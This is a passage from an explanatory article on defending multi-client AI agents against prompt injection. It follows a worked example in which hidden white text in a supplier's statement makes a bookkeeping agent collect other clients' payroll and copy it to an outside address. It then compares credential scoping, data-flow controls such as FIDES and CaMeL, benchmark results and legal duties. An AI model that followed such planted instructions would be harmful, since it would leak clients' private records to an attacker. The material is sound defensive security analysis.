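Suppose the pot supplier now uses the white text on its statement to request the latest payroll summary of every business the agent can look up, with a copy of the reply sent to an outside address. The garden centre attaches the statement to a ticket about its March payment. To isolate the effect of the credentials, suppose also that the model follows the instructions and the employee who reviews the draft notices nothing odd.

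In the first version of the firm, the agent uses one service account for all 40 clients. The model calls the lookup function with client number 17, then 18, and so on. The accounting system confirms that the service account covers each client and returns 40 payroll summaries. The model puts them in the draft and adds the outside address, and the employee sends the draft.

In the second version, the firm has 40 credentials but loads them all each morning so the agent can work through the queue in one long session. The lookup function still takes a client number from the model, and the software attaches the matching credential. When the model supplies the number 18, the accounting system returns the plumber's payroll. The attack succeeds just as it did with the shared account, although separate credentials still limit what a thief gets by copying one of them. In one respect this version is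 worse, because the long session leaves records from earlier tickets in the context window.

In the third version, each session covers one client. Before the model starts, ordinary software determines that the ticket belongs to the garden centre and gets a credential that can read only that client's ledger and expires after ten minutes. The model follows the note and requests client 18's payroll, but the accounting system returns an error. The other 38 requests fail in the same way. The draft still contains the garden centre's own payroll and the extra recipient.

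| Step | Shared account | 40 credentials in one session | One client per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the note | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| The model follows it | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| The model copies other clients' records from the context window | None there, if each ticket starts a new session | Not stopped | None there |
| The model requests other clients' payroll | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped by the accounting system |
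| The garden centre's own payroll enters the draft | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| The draft goes to the outside address | Stopped only by a limit on recipients or an alert employee | The same | The same |

The ten-minute limit helps against theft, because a credential that someone later finds in a log file will have expired. It does not stop the note, because the agent acts on the note while the credential is still valid.

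### Choosing the client outside the model

The third version works only if the planted text can't influence the choice of client. A client that logs in to a support portal has already identified itself. With email, the firm can match the sender's address to its client list, as long as its mail server checks that the address is genuine. A ticket that matches no client can wait for an employee.

Having a model read the ticket to decide which client it concerns would be a mistake, because a line such as "this query relates to client 18" could then select the plumber's credential, and every later check would succeed. Planted text can also influence the client number the model enters during the session. The firm can remove the client number field from the lookup function and have its own code supply the number from the ticket record.

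OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised, so security teams also have to verify on whose behalf an agent acts. In systems that connect models to tools through MCP, the host application is an obvious place to do this. Gaire and colleagues explain that the model never connects to a data source directly. The host runs the model and passes on its requests, so it can check each one first.

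Matching a request to the right client doesn't prove that the request is genuine. Someone who breaks into the garden centre's mailbox can ask for the centre's payroll, and the agent will look it up with the right credential. The firm can reduce this risk by sending sensitive records only through the portal.

### Narrower tokens and filtered rows

OAuth, the system behind the tokens in the Drift breach, has a standard method for getting a narrow token from a broad one. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it in 2020 as RFC 8693, under the name "token exchange". A program sends an authorisation server the token it already holds and specifies the service and permissions it needs. If the server's rules allow the request, it returns a new token. The bookkeeping firm could keep the broad token in a small program, usually called a broker, that the model can't call. For the garden centre's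 ticket, the broker would exchange the broad token for a narrow one for reading ledger 17.

The standard defines how to request a narrower token, but the accounting service has to offer one. If the narrowest permission it offers is "read every ledger this account can open", the new token will be no narrower, and the firm has to enforce the limit in its own software. The broad token also stays valid after the exchange, so the broker that holds it needs better protection than any other system the firm runs.

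MCP has a related rule against "token passthrough". An MCP server must not accept a token meant for a different service or forward the token it receives to another service. Without this rule, an accounting system might receive the user's token from a connector and be unable to tell which program was calling. The rule stops tokens from reaching services their issuer didn't intend, but it doesn't reduce what any token can access. A connector can obey it and still use its own account for all 40 ledgers.

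A firm that keeps its clients' records in its own database can separate them with row-level security. An administrator attaches a rule to a table, such as one that makes a row visible only if its client number matches the client number of the current connection. The database then adds this condition to every query on the table, even one that selects every row.

The weak point is the connection's client number, which many programs store in a setting that any query can change. If the model writes its own queries, a planted note could get it to set the number to 18 first and then read the plumber's rows with the rule still in force. This would need a connector that accepts several commands in one query, as TrendAI's attack on its support agent did. It is safer to give each client a separate database login and have the rule use that login, or to offer the model a few fixed queries. The firm also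 has to make sure that the agent's login isn't exempt from the rules, as it was in the Supabase demonstration.

### Search indexes, memories and AgentSecBench

None of these controls covers a search index or a memory that the agent uses for every client. The same principle applies there, so code should supply the client number and apply the filter before any text reaches the model. The firm can keep 40 separate indexes, or one shared index with a client number on every passage. Separate indexes take more work to maintain, but forgetting the filter on a shared index exposes every client's data.

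In *AgentSecBench*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tested how much it matters whether the filter comes before the model. They put two tenants' documents in one context window. The user asked only about the first tenant. The second tenant's document contained a secret marker, and a planted comment told the model to ignore tenant boundaries and reveal it. They ran eight such cases on each of two models and compared several defences.

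| Defence | Leaks in 16 cases |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Markers around the untrusted text, labelling it as data | 9 |
| A filter that removes suspicious lines | 2 |
| Removal of the other tenant's text before the model answers | 0 |

A model can't repeat a marker it never received, so the zero was guaranteed and should hold for any model and any wording of the attack. The other three figures are weak evidence about current products, because both models were tiny, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. There were also so few cases that the markers may not be worse than no defence. The labels in the test were perfect, but a real index may contain a file saved under the wrong client, or a single document about two clients, and then the filter lets the wrong text through.

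In another part of the experiment, a tool's output contained an instruction to take a forbidden action, such as sending an external email. The tenant filter had no effect, and the models proposed the forbidden action in all 16 cases. Removing forbidden actions from the text the models read reduced this to zero. Alpay and Alpay add that a real system must also check each action after the model proposes it, since a model could propose a forbidden one without being instructed to. For the bookkeeping firm, separating clients' records would not restrict which actions the agent can take.

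Memories also need to be divided by client, because even an ordinary user may be able to write to them. Chu cites an attack called MINJA, in which someone who could only send queries to an agent planted malicious entries in its memory in 98.2% of attempts. *SPA* (2026) goes further than dividing the memory. It attaches restrictions to whatever an agent saves, and those restrictions still apply when a later request uses the saved text. The component that plans the agent's actions doesn't see that text again. Within one client's memory, this could stop the agent from treating the pot supplier's note as the firm's own rule in June.

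### Limiting exit routes

In the third version of the firm, the note still puts the garden centre's payroll in a draft with an outside recipient. The firm can remove the recipient field from the reply function and have its code send every reply to the contact on file, so that the supplier's extra address has no effect, whatever the model writes. It can also send replies as plain text, block remote pictures on the review screen, and give the agent no way to make web requests.

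Some data can still reach the supplier. The garden centre may forward the bookkeeper's answer to show that it paid in March, and if the answer includes a list of purchases from competing suppliers, the pot supplier gets that list from the client. Contacts at one client also differ in what they may see. A shop assistant who handles supplier queries shouldn't receive the payroll, even though it belongs to her employer. For a payment query, the firm could therefore issue a credential that covers the purchase ledger but not payroll.

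### CaMeL and FIDES

Some researchers have tried to control where each piece of data may go, so that an agent can read hostile text while holding private records. Most of their systems build on the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans the work and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A second model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. The second model's answers go into variables, which the first model can pass to a tool without seeing their contents.

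Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL on this pattern in 2025. Its planning model writes a complete program from the user's request before the agent reads any data, so a supplier's statement can't add a step. The statement can supply an invoice number, for example, but the program has already fixed what happens to it.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a more flexible system from Microsoft called FIDES. It attaches two labels to every piece of data, one for whether the source is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result inherits the stricter label. If $R(x)$ is the set of people who may read $x$, then anything derived from both $x$ and $y$ has the readers

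$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y).$$

At the bookkeeping firm, the allowed readers might be the firm and the garden centre for the garden centre's ledger, and the firm and the plumber for the plumber's payroll. Only the firm may read a draft that uses both, so a rule that every recipient must be an allowed reader would stop the agent from sending it to the garden centre. The agent could still work with both clients' records, which separate sessions would prevent. The tested policies were looser. They also let a message go to people who weren't allowed readers if the agent had decided to send it before untrusted text could affect that decision. A firm with duties to 40 clients would probably want to drop that exception.

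Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They checked each case and counted 152 planted instructions that an agent without protection carried out. With FIDES and its policies, none succeeded. They did not count attacks that only changed the text of an answer, so the supplier's false bank account number could still appear in a reply. They also note that a planted instruction could still make the second model return an empty summary.

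The protection was expensive. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Type of task | Unprotected agent | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 41% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 47.6% |

The banking tasks are the closest to bookkeeping. Many of them required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what the policies are meant to prevent. The firm has this problem with every ticket, because FIDES depends on the request being trusted, and a client's ticket isn't trusted.

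Costa and colleagues suggest a partial solution in which the second model reads the text but can return only a yes or no, or one item from a fixed list. At the bookkeeping firm, the list might contain "payment query", "missing receipt" and "other". A planted note could still make the agent choose the wrong item, but it couldn't add an instruction.

Even with better models, data-flow policies still reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, ran CaMeL with four recent models on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. It completed 13 to 17 tasks with its policies off, but only 4 to 6 with them on. Their own system, ELBA, completed 8 to 10 with policies on and took about three times as long to run. The comparison may favor their system, but enforcing the policies also cut ELBA's completed tasks by nearly half.

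All four models resisted every standard attack in that test, even without policies, but that resistance depends on how well they recognise known attacks. To test whether the policies were still needed, Zhou and colleagues forced the part of their agent that had read a planted instruction to follow it. Up to 42% of these attacks succeeded without policies, but none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded with them. This protection would hold even for a model that followed every planted instruction.

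Limiting each session to one client gives up much less on an ordinary ticket. The garden centre's question never required the plumber's ledger, so removing access to the ledger shouldn't make the question harder to answer. AgentSecBench slightly supports this, since its agents scored the same on ordinary requests with and without the tenant filter, though the score only checked for expected words. It makes sense to separate clients first, then consider data-flow labels for work that needs both untrusted text and private records.

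### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties on Meta's checklist in one session, according to Conffab's 2025 repost of the text. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads new messages from anyone, searches the existing inbox and sends replies, much like the bookkeeping agent.

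The bookkeeping firm could apply the rule by splitting the job between two sessions. The first would read the supplier's statement, with no access to private records, and return only an invoice number and a date. The second would use those values to look up the payment and draft the reply. It would read no untrusted text, as long as software checks that the values are a number and a date.

Critics accept the rule as a start but doubt its fallback, which is to have a person supervise any agent that needs all three. Evoke Security (2025) objects that human approval moves the burden to the user, "which we know fails". It wants developers to map each workflow and look for threats during design. Evoke sells security services, but its objection to human approval doesn't depend on that.

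The rule also permits some unsafe agents, although the diagram in the repost labels every pair of properties "Safe". For example, an agent that reads strangers' tickets and can change records has only two of the properties if none of the records are private, but a planted ticket could still make it delete the records.

For a firm with many clients, the main problem is that the rule treats access to private data as a yes-or-no question. An agent with only the garden centre's ledger counts as having access, and so does an agent with all 40 clients' ledgers. The first and third versions of the firm therefore get the same result, although one exposes 40 clients and the other exposes one. The rule helps the firm decide what an agent may do in a session, but the firm needs another rule for how many clients the session may cover.

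### Work that needs several clients' data

Separate sessions make some legitimate questions harder to answer. Finding out which clients still owe receipts for March is manageable, because each of the 40 sessions only has to return one number. A planted note in the garden centre's files could falsify the garden centre's number, but no model ever has two clients' records in its context.

This doesn't work when the answer can't be a number. If an employee wants to know why several shops' margins fell in the spring, the agent may have to read invoices and correspondence from all of them. Labels like those in FIDES would suit this task, and the firm could use them to restrict the result to its own staff. Without such a system, the firm can prevent the session from sending anything out and let the employee read the answer on screen. A planted note could still distort the answer, so the employee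 would have to check it against the ledgers before telling a client anything.

### A broker or coordinator that can open everything

The firm's broker issues the credentials, so it must be able to obtain all 40. That makes it a target like Drift's token store. Short-lived credentials reduce what a thief can find elsewhere, but a thief who controls the broker can have it issue new ones.

Prompt injection can also reach the broker if a model is allowed to call it. Suppose the firm adds a coordinating agent that reads the queue, starts a session for each client and collects the results. If this agent can ask the broker for any client's credential, a note in one ticket can make it start 39 more sessions and gather the payroll from each. The firm would then be as exposed as in the first version, even though each session is separate. Chu warns that one compromised agent can spread an attack through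 a network of agents that trust each other.

The broker should therefore accept a ticket number from the ticket system and look up the client itself. If the firm wants a coordinating agent, it can let that agent see only the status of each job. Zhou and colleagues mention "one sub-agent per customer" as a policy that developers may want but ordinary sandboxes struggle to enforce. In ELBA, an agent can give a sub-agent tighter restrictions than its own but not looser ones. This prevents a sub-agent from gaining more access than its parent, but it doesn't help if the top agent starts with access to everything.

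### Approval by people who get tired

The employee who checks the drafts is the last barrier in all three versions. Gaire and colleagues report that human approval is the main defence in MCP systems, and often the only one. Approval also gets weaker with use. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites research on "confirmation fatigue", in which people who see frequent security prompts begin to approve them without careful thought.

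They argue that the drawbacks of systems like FIDES look smaller once human approvals are counted. Earlier comparisons set a protected agent working alone against an unprotected one that, in practice, would need a person's consent for anything important. On AgentDojo, using the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals over the tasks it completed. FIDES needed about 19, because software could show that the other actions were safe. With no approvals at all, FIDES completed 50.1% of the tasks and the ordinary agent 24.3%. The researchers belong to the Microsoft group that built FIDES. They assumed that a person would always approve the right actions, so the study measures how often people would have to decide, not how well they would do it.

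Their improved agent, Prudentia, has access to the policies when it plans and can ask a person to vouch for a document once. If a trustworthy email contains ten small jobs, the person makes one decision instead of approving each job separately. At the bookkeeping firm, however, an employee who vouches for the supplier's statement could also be vouching for the white text she can't see. The review screen would have to show the text that the model received, including the hidden parts.

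Separating clients also makes her job easier. She no longer has to check the reply to the garden centre for the plumber's payroll, so she can concentrate on whether the answer is right. Reading the draft isn't enough to verify a change of bank details, so she should call the supplier on a number the firm already has.

### What 40 credentials cost

If the firm renews 40 long-lived keys by hand every 90 days, that is about 160 renewals a year. At ten minutes each, they take about 27 hours, and each time someone could paste the plumber's key into the garden centre's slot. A broker removes most of this work, but somebody has to build and maintain it, and when it fails the agent can't answer any tickets.

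As a simpler option, a small firm can keep the shared account for now, start a new session for each ticket, and have its own code fill in the client number on every request. In the walkthrough, the note's request for client 18 would then fail in the firm's software, before it reached the accounting system. This takes one change to the lookup function and no new credentials. But a bug in that code, or any other tool that uses the same account, restores access to all 40 ledgers, because the accounting system would still accept the requests. Separate credentials add a second check that doesn't depend on the firm's own code.

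Separate credentials are easier to justify if the firm handles payroll and bank details, or plans to let the agent send replies or change records by itself. They also let the firm cancel a single credential when a client leaves. If something goes wrong, the firm can check the log to see whose books the agent opened.

### Legal duties

Two articles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) apply to agents and shared credentials, though the regulation mentions neither. Article 28 covers processors, which handle personal data on someone else's behalf, as a bookkeeping firm often does when it runs a client's payroll. A client may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of security. The contract must limit the processor to the client's documented instructions. The processor also needs the client's written authorisation before it brings in another processor, and the company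 that supplies the firm's AI model will often be one.

Article 32 requires both the client and the firm to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. It also calls for testing them regularly. A shared credential isn't automatically a breach, but a firm that exposed 40 payrolls through one ticket would have to explain why it hadn't restricted each session to one client, especially since the cheapest way to do so is a small software change.

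Lawyers in the United States have a similar duty under Rule 1.6(c) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which binds them where their state has adopted it. The rule requires "reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorised access to client information and its inadvertent disclosure. The official comment says what is reasonable depends on factors including how sensitive the information is, how likely disclosure would be without further safeguards, what those safeguards would cost, and whether they would make it harder to represent clients. A law firm could use the last factor to defend letting an agent search all its past cases for a useful argument. It would be harder to defend giving the same access to an agent that only answers one client's question about a bill.
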